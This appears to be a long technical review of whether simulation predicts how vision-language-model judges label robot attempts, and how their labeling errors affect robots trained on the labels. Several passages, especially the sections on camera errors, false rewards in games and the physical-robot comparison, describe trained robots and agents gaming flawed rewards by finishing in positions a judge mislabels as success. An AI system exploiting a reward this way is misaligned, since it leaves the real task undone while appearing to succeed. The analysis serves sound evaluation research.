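Simulators supply the true outcome of every attempt, so testing a judge in simulation costs much less than paying people to label real recordings. A laboratory could hope to learn three different things from such a test:

- which of several judges is the most accurate
- how accurate a given judge will be on real recordings
- how much its labels will change when someone moves the camera or samples different frames

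A simulation can correctly predict which of two judges is more accurate without predicting how accurate each is or how often their labels change with the camera view. Suppose two judges have balanced accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 in simulation but 0.75 and 0.65 on real recordings. Their ranking is the same, but both accuracies are 15 points too high in simulation. Switching between two cameras might also change 5% of labels in simulation but 20% on the real robot.

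There is fairly good evidence that simulation predicts how judges will rank on real robots when the judges differ a lot in quality. Simulation is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on a particular task, although other people's real recordings are no better. There is very little evidence on whether simulation predicts the effect of changing the camera view or frame sampling.

### Ranking the judges

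FailBench allows the broadest comparison, because the same thirteen judges labeled attempts from eleven real sources and two simulated ones that contain both successes and failures. Navasardyan and colleagues averaged each judge's balanced accuracy separately over the real and simulated sources. The judges ranked almost identically on the two averages, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95.

One simulated source comes from Robometer's test data and contains attempts in the simulators MetaWorld and LIBERO. The other is SimplerEnv, where three control programs operate a simulated Google robot. Both show each attempt from a single fixed camera.

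| Judge | Average of real sources | SimplerEnv | Robometer (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

The paper does not report a correlation for each simulated source, so we calculated them from the published scores. Across all thirteen judges, the ranking on real sources has a correlation of 0.80 with the ranking on SimplerEnv and 0.79 with the ranking on the Robometer source. The correlation between the two simulated rankings is lower, at 0.48, in large part because RoboReward-8B came second on SimplerEnv and last on the Robometer source. Averaging the two sources evens out such differences, which is why the combined ranking matches the real one so well.

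A correlation of 0.80 means that one simulated source ranks these judges about as well as a typical real source does. When we compare the ranking on each real source with the average of the other ten, the correlations range from 0.40 to 0.93, with a median of 0.81. The lowest is for the BridgeData V2 failures, a source created by Guardian's own developers. Guardian ranked first there but only about eighth on the other real sources, so the ranking from any single source can be misleading.

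### Why weak judges raise the correlation

Four of the thirteen judges averaged below 0.55 on the real sources, barely better than guessing. Almost any test would rank them below Gemini 3 Flash, and each of these easy comparisons raises the correlation between simulation and real results.

The formula for the Spearman correlation shows how much this can matter. For n judges without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

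where d is the difference between a judge's two ranks. Imagine a test that always separates the five best judges from the other eight but orders the judges within each group at random. A random order of k judges gives an average Σd² of (k³ − k)/6, which is 20 for the group of five and 84 for the group of eight. The correlation is then 1 − 6 × 104/2,184, or about 0.71 on average. This test would look useful, yet it could not help anyone choose among the five best.

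Among the five best judges on FailBench, the correlation with the real ranking is 0.90 for the Robometer source and −0.31 for SimplerEnv. Qwen3-VL-8B came first on SimplerEnv but fourth on the real sources.

Five judges are too few for either number to be strong evidence. A correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The scores also vary between runs. Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemma on SimplerEnv by 0.72 to 0.69 in the main test, but Gemma won by 0.727 to 0.693 when Navasardyan and colleagues ran both again for their cropping experiments. A laboratory choosing between two good judges shouldn't rely on one simulated source, although these results don't prove that simulation ranks good judges badly.

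### Predicting a judge's accuracy

On average, the thirteen judges scored 1.3 points higher on the simulated sources than on the real ones. The gap shrinks to 0.3 points without REASSEMBLE, a set of assembly recordings on which every judge did badly. The two simulated sources contain no comparable assembly work, so the larger gap may reflect task difficulty more than how the images look.

Individual judges differ more between simulation and real recordings. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 0.75 in simulation and 0.68 on real recordings, and Qwen3-VL-4B also dropped 7 points. ViFailback-8B, a fine-tuned failure detector, scored 6 points higher on the real recordings. The typical difference between a judge's simulated and real averages was 2.7 points in either direction.

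That is good enough for many purposes when predicting a judge's average over eleven sources, but a laboratory usually has one kind of robot and a few tasks. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.77 in simulation, while its scores on individual real sources ranged from 0.60 to 0.90. The simulated average differs from its score on an individual real source by 9.5 points on average. Its real average of 0.76 differs by the same amount. Tasks and set-ups vary so much that replacing the simulated sources with real ones from other laboratories would not have helped.

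A small test on the laboratory's own recordings would give a better estimate. If people label 50 successes and 50 failures, and the judge's true balanced accuracy is 0.80, the measured value will be off by about 3 percentage points on average.

Navasardyan and colleagues are more worried about simulation. They found that scores varied more on real sources, and suggest that simulated tests hide differences between judges. But the thirteen averages cover nearly the same range in both settings, 0.50 to 0.76 on real recordings and 0.51 to 0.77 in simulation. Scores may vary more on real sources because those sources differ from one another.

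### Does an improvement in simulation carry over?

Developers also use simulation to decide how to train a judge. Liang and colleagues tested three training methods for Robometer on both LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks, and real recordings from unfamiliar scenes. The first method trained Robometer only on progress scores, the second also trained it to compare attempts, and the third added failed attempts to the training data.

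| Training | Kendall's tau, simulated | Kendall's tau, real | Value-order correlation, simulated | Value-order correlation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Kendall's tau, which here measures how well the judge ranks whole attempts, puts the three versions in the same order in simulation and on real recordings. The order differs for value-order correlation, which fell in simulation when the developers added comparisons but rose slightly on real recordings. The three values from real recordings differ by only 0.02, so their order may not mean anything. As explained in the section on frame spacing, value-order correlation uses only successful recordings and is higher when a judge's scores rise over time.

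The size of each improvement in simulation did not predict its size on real recordings, even for tau. Adding comparisons raised tau by 0.11 in simulation and 0.23 on real recordings. Adding failures raised it by 0.18 in simulation but only 0.10 on real recordings. A developer who could make only one of these changes might have chosen the wrong one based on the simulated results.

The judges in the two tests shared a training method but not training data, so the fall in tau, for example from 0.92 to 0.64, can't be attributed solely to the move from renders to real footage. For the LIBERO-90 test, Liang and colleagues trained the judges on 1,709 successful demonstrations from other LIBERO tasks, adding 1,929 failures for the last version. The training and test data therefore came from the same simulator. For the real test, they trained the judges on their collection of about a million recordings,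 leaving out the failures for the first two versions. The 976 real test recordings came from three institutions and showed six kinds of body, including human hands.

The real test was also harder because it included partial successes, which can be difficult to tell from failures or full successes, while the LIBERO-90 test paired successes with failures. Liang and colleagues seem to have had doubts about simulated failures. They did not report Kendall's tau for another test set, because all of its failures were simulated.

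### Ranking robots is a different problem

Many papers report that simulation predicts real performance very well, but most of them measure the robot's performance rather than labeling quality. They test whether the control program that succeeds most often in simulation also succeeds most often on a physical robot. Even when a VLM judge does the scoring, the result depends on the simulator and the control programs as well as the judge.

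SimplerEnv is the best-known case. *RobotArena ∞*, which builds on SimplerEnv's approach, describes SimplerEnv's results as strongly correlated with real tests. But SimplerEnv uses the simulator's record of where things are to decide success, without a VLM judge, so the correlation provides no evidence about VLM judges.

*RobotArena ∞* uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge and gives it the simulator's record as well as the frames. Each attempt's score is the average of the judge's progress scores over the last 30% of the frames. *RobotArena ∞* also collected 8,749 comparisons from online workers who watched pairs of simulated videos. The workers and the judge ranked six control models in the same order. The judge's scores agreed better with human scores when it had information from the simulator than when it had only images, which are usually all that a real recording provides.

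The comparison with physical robots was much smaller. The team recreated one task, putting a carrot on a plate, and ran three of the control models in both settings. Two succeeded in both and one failed in both. This checks the simulated physics and scenery, since people could see whether the carrot was on the plate. It doesn't test how well Gemini labels real footage.

In R2S-Eval, Wang, Ruan and colleagues compared VLM judges' rankings of robot control models with tests on a real humanoid robot. They trained six control models twice, once on real recordings and once on simulated ones, and ran the versions trained on simulated recordings in a matching simulator. Eight open VLMs then compared pairs of simulated videos. The resulting rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.94 to 1.00 with the control models' success rates on the real robot.

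Some of that agreement was easy to achieve. Three of the control models succeeded in 54% to 66% of the real attempts and the other three in 2% to 7%. A judge that could only tell those two groups apart would get an average correlation of 0.77.

The real and simulated success rates behind this comparison also agree more closely than chance would lead us to expect. The team ran each control model 20 times per task on the real robot and 200 times in simulation. Even if the true success rates were identical, chance would produce an average difference of about 9 points for the three better models, but the published difference is 2.5 points. The paper does not explain this, and another laboratory should repeat the test before anyone relies on the numbers.

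Three people checked the judges on 200 pairs of videos in each of the two simulated settings, which measures how well the judges' preferences match human ones on renders. Wang, Ruan and colleagues also showed the judges each pair in both orders, and the judges preferred the same video 91.5% of the time. In the other 8.5% of cases, mostly pairs of similar quality, changing the order alone flipped the preference. Random ordering keeps such errors from favoring one control model, but the individual labels are still unreliable.

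### Checking the judge on one kind of image and using it on another

Evaluators based on learned world models need a judge that works on generated video. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, the developers of WorldGym, a 2025 evaluator of this kind, found that GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on labels from RT-1, a collection of real robot recordings. They then used GPT-4o to label attempts that a world model had generated. On FailBench, GPT-4o averaged 0.69 on real sources and never scored above 0.85 on any of them. The 0.89 accuracy did not hold on these other real recordings, so there is less reason to expect it to hold on generated ones.

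Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, tested a newer world model on 90 real sessions for each of six control models. The world model received the first image of each session and the robot's actions, and generated the rest of the video. GPT-5 then judged whether the generated attempt succeeded. The predicted success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 with the real ones.

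The team also reports a mean maximum rank violation of 0.002. This measure takes the pairs of control models that the test puts in the wrong order, finds each model's largest real difference in success rate among its pairs, and averages over all the models. With six models, a value of 0.002 could mean that two models only 0.6 percentage points apart swapped places. This is strong evidence that the whole system ranks control models well, but neither number measures GPT-5's accuracy on individual videos.

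| Evaluator | What decides success or preference | Comparison used to check it | Images in that comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | The simulator's record | Real success rates | None, since no VLM is involved |
| RobotArena ∞ | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the simulator's record | Human scores and preferences | Renders |
| R2S-Eval | Eight open VLMs | Preferences of three people | Renders |
| WorldGym | GPT-4o | Existing success labels | Real recordings |
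| Tu, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Real success rates | Generated video |

AutoEval, which tests control programs on physical robots, shows the same gap even though it involves no simulation. Navasardyan and colleagues note that AutoEval compared its complete system with human evaluation but did not measure its success classifier separately.

### How biased labels can still rank robots correctly

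A short calculation shows why a judge that mislabels many attempts can still rank control programs correctly. Let p be a control program's true success rate. Let a be the share of its successes that the judge labels as successes, and b the share of its failures that the judge wrongly labels as successes. The success rate that the judge reports is

q = b + (a − b)p.

If a and b are the same for every program and a is larger than b, q rises linearly with p. The correlation between p and q is then 1, apart from chance variation, however biased the labels are.

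GPT-5.4's results on video from the better world model, described in the previous section, give realistic values of a = 18/50 = 0.36 and b = 2/50 = 0.04. With these values, three control programs with true success rates of 20%, 50% and 80% would appear to succeed about 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The labels would rank the programs correctly, but a laboratory that used them to select training data would discard nearly two-thirds of the successful recordings.

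The bias makes even ranking harder, because a true difference of 10 points between two programs shrinks to 3.2 points in the judge's results. When the programs succeed about half the time, the laboratory would need about six times as many attempts to detect this difference as reliably as with perfect labels.

The ranking can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between programs. Suppose program X succeeds in 70% of its attempts and program Y in 60%. X tends to finish with the robot's arm in front of the camera, so the judge recognizes only 60% of X's successes but 90% of Y's. If it also labels 10% of each program's failures as successes, X appears to succeed 45% of the time and Y 58%, which puts them in the wrong order.

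Different programs also fail in different ways. If X usually picks up the wrong object and Y usually stops just short of inserting a peg, the judge will probably miss more of Y's failures. Solving the equation for p corrects the reported success rate, but only if a and b were measured for that program on that kind of image. Values measured on renders or for another program may give the wrong correction.

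### Taking preference labels to a real robot

RL-VLM-F, which builds a reward from a VLM's comparisons of simulated images, is one of the few labeling methods that researchers have moved from simulation to a physical robot. Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, adapted it to existing recordings. They used it first on four simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and straightening a rope, and then to train a physical robot to pull a sleeve up a person's arm.

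The real data came from 485 attempts by a robot to dress people in an earlier study, some of which failed. The team randomly chose 4,000 pairs of images and asked the VLM which image in each pair showed better progress. They then fitted a reward to the answers and trained the robot on it.

When another robot's arm stood in for the human arm, the trained robot covered 83% of it on average, compared with 32% for a method that imitated the recordings. On a manikin, both covered about 90%.

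Venkataraman and colleagues describe several labeling errors on the real images. Because of the camera angle, the VLM sometimes failed to detect that the robot was holding the garment and treated the person as already dressed. It once reported a hanger that wasn't there. Early in an attempt, the cloth had moved so little that the model often couldn't identify which image showed more progress, so the team compared only images taken some time apart.

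We can't compare label quality between the simulated and real tasks because the number of wrong real labels isn't reported. The judge also changed, from Gemini 1.0 Pro for the simulated labels to GPT-4o for the real ones. Even if both accuracies were known, a difference between them could come from the model, the task or the move to real images.

The robot's success doesn't show how accurate the labels were. In one of the simulated tests, Venkataraman and colleagues took correct preference labels and reversed each with a probability of 50%, which leaves no information in them. Robots trained on expert recordings with these labels still opened the drawer 99% of the time, because the recordings themselves were good enough to learn from. The labels probably mattered more for dressing, where the data did not come from experts, but we still can't infer their accuracy from the result.

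### Predicting the effect of a new camera or different frames

A simulation can predict how sensitive labels are to presentation only if a change in presentation affects labels the same way in simulated and real footage. None of the studies above tested this with matching real and simulated attempts. FailBench's cropping experiment comes closest, because Navasardyan and colleagues cropped real and simulated images in the same way. Cropping shows the judge less of the scene, as a narrower field of view would.

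The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, when Gemini 3 Flash chose the region to crop.

| Judge | SimplerEnv | Robometer (simulated) | Average of real sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.7 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.0 | −0.3 | +2.4 |

Cropping helped the two judges by a similar average amount on real recordings, but the simulated results would not have predicted this. Gemini's results on SimplerEnv suggested a gain five times as large, while Gemma's results on both simulated sources suggested that cropping was useless. Part of this mismatch is chance, because scores vary between runs. The real and simulated attempts also involved different tasks.

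AnyviewMeter's advantage over averaging two cameras' scores was also larger in simulation (41% to 69%) than on a real robot (about 21%). But the tasks, cameras and definitions of progress also differed, so we can't attribute the smaller gain to the change from simulation to a real robot.

### A paired test

A proper test would show a judge the same attempts as real footage and as renders, each from the same two cameras. It could work as follows:

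1. Researchers record several hundred attempts on a real robot with two calibrated cameras running at once. The attempts include failures that happened naturally. A tracking system records the positions of the objects, and people record the outcomes.
2. For each frame, the software places the simulated robot and objects in their recorded positions. It does not simulate the physics again, because a small error in a collision could turn a failure into a success.
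3. The simulator renders every attempt from both camera positions. The judge receives the same prompt, number of frames and resolution for the renders as for the real footage.
4. The judge labels each attempt from camera A and camera B in both versions. It also labels identical inputs twice, as a baseline.

For each version, the researchers calculate

E = (flip rate between cameras) − (flip rate between identical runs).

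If E is 12% for the real footage, a value of 11% for the renders means the simulation has predicted the effect of this camera change well, while 3% would wrongly suggest that the change has little effect. Researchers would also compare the judge's accuracy from each camera.

The two flip rates could match even if different attempts flip. Suppose 45 of 300 labels flip in each version. If the flips are unrelated, only about 7 attempts will flip in both. The simulation would then predict how many labels to distrust but not which ones. If 35 attempts flipped in both, a laboratory could use renders to find the kinds of attempts that people should check.

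The test would need a few hundred attempts. If 15% of the labels flip on real footage and 10% on renders, measuring the difference to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take about 330 attempts. Fewer would be enough if the same attempts tend to flip in both versions. The test should include several judges of similar quality, so that a few very weak ones can't make the simulation seem to predict real results better than it does.

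Tracking is the hardest part. In assembly tasks, a 2-millimeter position error could change the correct label, so people would have to compare the frames of each render that determine the label with the real footage.

Existing recordings may be enough for part of this test. The robot used by Wang, Ruan and colleagues recorded simultaneously from cameras on its head and wrists. Comparing their successful simulated replays with the real recordings could show whether switching from the head camera to a wrist camera makes a judge miss successes equally often in both, but not how often the switch makes it accept a failure.

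Testing one camera change would give only one comparison between simulation and real footage. Once the paired recordings exist, researchers can also vary the number of frames, their spacing and the image resolution without running the robot again. With eight or ten such changes, they could see whether the ones that alter the most labels in simulation also alter the most on real footage.

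## Do these errors harm a robot trained on the labels?

These errors can harm the robot, but their size matters less than whether they change which behavior earns the most reward. A camera view that raises every score by 0.1 may do no harm, but the robot can be trained to fail if the view causes the judge to misread one particular situation.

### Constant errors and errors that depend on the situation

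Suppose a robot is learning to put an apple in a bowl, and the judge scores its progress using images from one of three cameras. The scores from camera A are correct, and those from camera B are all 0.1 too high. Camera C stands low on the table, so an apple behind the bowl shows above the rim and seems to be inside.

| Position of the apple | Camera A | Camera B | Camera C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it started | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
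| In the gripper, above the bowl | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| In the bowl | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| On the table behind the bowl | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

If the reward is the increase in score, the total reward for an attempt is its last score minus its first. Putting the apple in the bowl gets a reward of 0.80 with any of the cameras, so camera B's error cancels out. Leaving the apple behind the bowl gets 0.10 with cameras A and B but 0.75 with camera C.

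That is still less than 0.80, but the wrong place may be easier to reach. If the robot can drop the apple behind the bowl in 9 of 10 attempts but into the bowl in only 5 of 10, and earns nothing otherwise, its average reward from camera C is about 0.68 for aiming behind the bowl and 0.40 for aiming into it. Training will then favor the spot behind the bowl.

Camera B's error matters when a score threshold determines success. If a score above 0.8 counts as success and ends the attempt, the attempt ends while the gripper is still holding the apple, so the robot never has to release it.

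Using the score as the reward at every step causes a different problem, even from camera A. A robot that holds the apple above the bowl for 100 steps collects 75 points, while one that drops it in and ends the attempt collects 0.9. In experiments on a physical robot, Liang and colleagues therefore subtracted 1 at every step until the judge labeled the attempt a success. A robot that holds the apple for 100 steps then loses 25 points from camera A and 15 from camera B, so finishing is better from both. But the robot now gains a lot from a false success, because it stops the penalty.

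Errors like camera C's do less damage if the robot also receives a correct reward for success. Let Φ(s) be the judge's score for state s, and let γ be the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose each step adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the correct reward, where s′ is the next state. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), because everything in between cancels. If the software sets Φ to 0 at the end of the attempt, only −Φ(s_0) remains, and nothing the robot does can change that. The judge's errors can then slow learning but can't change which behavior is best. Simulators can supply the correct success reward, but on a physical robot the judge often has to supply that too.

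Training can also make a rare error common. If 1 in 100 old recordings ends with the apple behind the bowl, a judge that mislabels only those recordings as successes is still 99% accurate. But a robot trained with that judge may end most of its attempts with the apple there. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *SOLE-R1* that robots trained on rewards from models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro quickly found behaviors that scored well without completing the task.

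### When most attempts fail

A robot that has just started learning fails most of the time, so the judge has many chances to mislabel a failure as a success. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed and the judge correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures, which matches the best judge's average balanced accuracy of 0.77 on FailBench. In 1,000 attempts, it would label about 38 of the 50 successes and about 219 of the 950 failures as successful, so only about 15% of the attempts with that label would be actual successes.

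In general, if a judge accepts a share a of successes and a share b of failures, and the robot's success rate is p, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes is

ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

| Robot's success rate | Real successes among accepted attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 80% | 93% |

When 5% of attempts succeed, a judge that recognized every success but still accepted 23% of failures would raise the share of accepted attempts that are real successes only from 15% to 19%. Accepting 4% of failures instead, without recognizing any more successes than before, would raise that share from 15% to 50%. Early in training, a camera that hides failures is therefore usually worse than one that hides successes.

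A robot can still learn from such labels if the errors are unrelated to what it does. A success gets an average label of 0.77 and a failure 0.23, so success is still rewarded more, though the robot needs more attempts to learn the difference. Training can go wrong when the judge accepts a particular kind of failure unusually often. Suppose the robot succeeds in 20% of its attempts when it reaches for the right object. Its average label is then 0.23 + 0.54 × 0.20, or about 0.34. If the judge accepts 60% of attempts with the wrong object, the robot gets a higher average label by always reaching for that one.

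### False rewards in simple games

In an early study of these errors, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play games instead of training robots. They used the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Minigrid (a world of simple shapes on a grid) and Crafter (a two-dimensional survival game). Their judges were CLIP-style models fine-tuned on expert play, and these models are much weaker than current judges.

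False positives, meaning rewards for behavior that did not follow the instruction, were common. The judges still gave high scores when the recording ran backwards, the instruction was negated, or the recording showed only the first of two instructed steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
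| The game's own reward | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With a judge that sees the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With a judge that compares moments | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| With a bonus for exploring, no judge | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Adding a judge lowered the agents' scores substantially in Minigrid and Crafter and didn't help in Montezuma's Revenge. The judge that compared moments did better than the single-frame judge in all three games. But the two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't reliably show how many frames a judge needs.

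To find out which errors did more harm, Huang and colleagues started with a perfect reward and either removed it from some places that deserved it or added a one-time reward of 0.1 in places that didn't. The added rewards, or false positives, lowered the agents' scores more. However, the two changes were not equally large, because the team removed rewards from a percentage of the few rewarded places but added false ones across a percentage of the whole map. They also acknowledge that games with such rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

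Their remedy, BiMI, gives a reward only once, when the judge's score passes a high threshold. It also gives a smaller reward for an instruction that the judge has very often marked as fulfilled in the recent past. With the single-frame judge, BiMI raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 and the Montezuma score from 0.142 to 0.162, but lowered the Crafter score from 9.4 to 8.0. The threshold is based on the scores of correct examples, so it would probably need resetting if a new camera shifted all the scores.

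### Do more accurate judges train better robots?

Lee and colleagues tested whether more accurate judges train better robots, using three simulated manipulation tasks. They saved copies of a judge at different stages of fine-tuning, measured each copy's mean absolute error on recordings it had not been trained on, and used each copy to train robots. The copies' accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the robots' performance, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 69% of the variation in performance.

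The copies ranged from a model with no fine-tuning to a fully trained one, and including very weak judges tends to raise a correlation. All the copies were given the same kind of simulated video. An undertrained judge may make scattered errors, while a badly placed camera can cause the same error every time the robot reaches a certain position. Two judges with the same mean absolute error could therefore do different amounts of harm.

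Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with the versions of Robometer they trained on simulated data. Robots learned to close a drawer and a microwave faster from the version trained with comparisons and failures than from the two versions that ranked attempts less accurately.

Accuracy may matter less when the robot only imitates recordings that the judge has accepted. The recordings are fixed, so the robot can't search for behavior that the judge mislabels. Du and colleagues trained one robot on attempts accepted by Flamingo and another on attempts accepted by the bespoke classifier. The first robot inserted the large gear in 30% of attempts and the second in 33%, although the classifier was the more accurate judge from the front camera. With 100 test attempts, though, the true difference could be from about 10 points in Flamingo's favor to 16 points in the classifier's.

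### Two judges on a physical robot

The clearest evidence of harm on a physical robot comes from Liang and colleagues. Their robot arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. An existing control model, π0, succeeded 20% of the time. The team then trained a smaller network to steer π0, using rewards from either Robometer or RoboReward-4B, one of Lee and colleagues' judges. An attempt also ended as a success when that judge's output was high enough, which meant a success probability above 0.6 for Robometer or a grade of 5 out of 5 for RoboReward.

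After at most 45 minutes of training, the robot succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

| Judge | Correct declarations of success in training | False declarations of success in training |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 6 | 45 |

Only 12% of RoboReward's declarations of success were correct, close to the 15% in the base-rate example. Liang and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to give the top score when the robot was handling the wrong object. Each false success ended the attempt early and stopped the penalty, so the training rewarded the mistake. The robot still improved from 20% to 55%, so the false successes did not prevent it from learning.

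The harm was greater in a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The robot often dropped the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often scored this 5 out of 5. The software then moved on to the second stage, where the base reward was one point higher at every step. By the end of training, the robot often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

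This is the same problem as with camera C, but on a physical robot, and the two runs did not differ in camera. Liang and colleagues changed the judge, its grading scale and its rule for success. Lee and colleagues varied only how much they trained their judge, Du and colleagues compared two success detectors, and Huang and colleagues varied the reward method and the kind of error. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of camera position, frame sampling or rendering on the trained robot.

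### Changing only what the judge sees

A few studies, all in simulation, have changed the judge's input and then trained a robot. Rocamonde and colleagues found in their kneeling experiment that most of the improvement came from more realistic colors and the rest from moving the camera. They did not test the new camera with the old colors, where it might have mattered more. The original camera also moved with the robot, which could make some of their other tasks impossible to judge. Luo and colleagues compared four camera positions and found that the best one depended on the task.

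Zhou and colleagues better isolated the camera's effect on the reward by giving the robot's control program positions from the simulator instead of images. Moving the camera therefore changed only the reward. With the encoder they had fine-tuned to ignore viewpoint, robots learned to press a button and open a drawer with high success from each of three cameras.

Two features of the method probably helped. The robot also received the simulator's correct reward for success, and the judge's part of the reward was

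σ(κ(r − θ)),

where r is the judge's score, κ sets how sharply the reward rises, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The threshold θ is a fixed quantile of the scores from the first 10,000 steps. If a camera adds 0.1 to every score, θ also rises by 0.1 and the reward stays the same. Resetting a threshold for each camera in this way removes a constant error, but not one like camera C's. Zhou and colleagues ran the three-camera test only with the fine-tuned encoder. Robots did worse with the original encoder in another test, but that test did not compare cameras.

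In SOLE-R1, Schroeder and colleagues ran the test closest to current practice. They varied the camera views and frames given to GPT-5 and Gemini, then trained robots on ten MetaWorld tasks using the resulting rewards. The robots learned best when the judge received an outside view with the current and previous frames. Adding wrist views or a longer history made the results worse. Gumbsch and colleagues similarly found that robots learned better when their judge received five frames instead of the full video. The robots' success rates in either study don't show whether the extra images caused more false successes or just made the rewards noisier.

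No published study with a physical robot appears to have moved only the judge's camera, measured the label errors from each position, and trained a robot on each set of labels. Tu and colleagues measured the errors from 17 simulated cameras but did not train a robot on the scores.

Such an experiment looks feasible. Two cameras would record every attempt, but the reward would come from only one. The judge, the prompt and the robot's own camera inputs would stay the same, and people would record the true outcomes. At 45 minutes per run, as in Liang and colleagues' test, five training runs with each camera would take about seven and a half hours of robot time, plus the final trials.

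The judge could also label footage from the unused camera without affecting the reward. If it independently mislabels 23% of successes and 23% of failures from each camera, it will accept an attempt from the reward camera and reject it from the other about 18% of the time, whatever the robot's success rate. If that share rises during training, the robot is probably learning to finish in positions that look right only from the reward camera.
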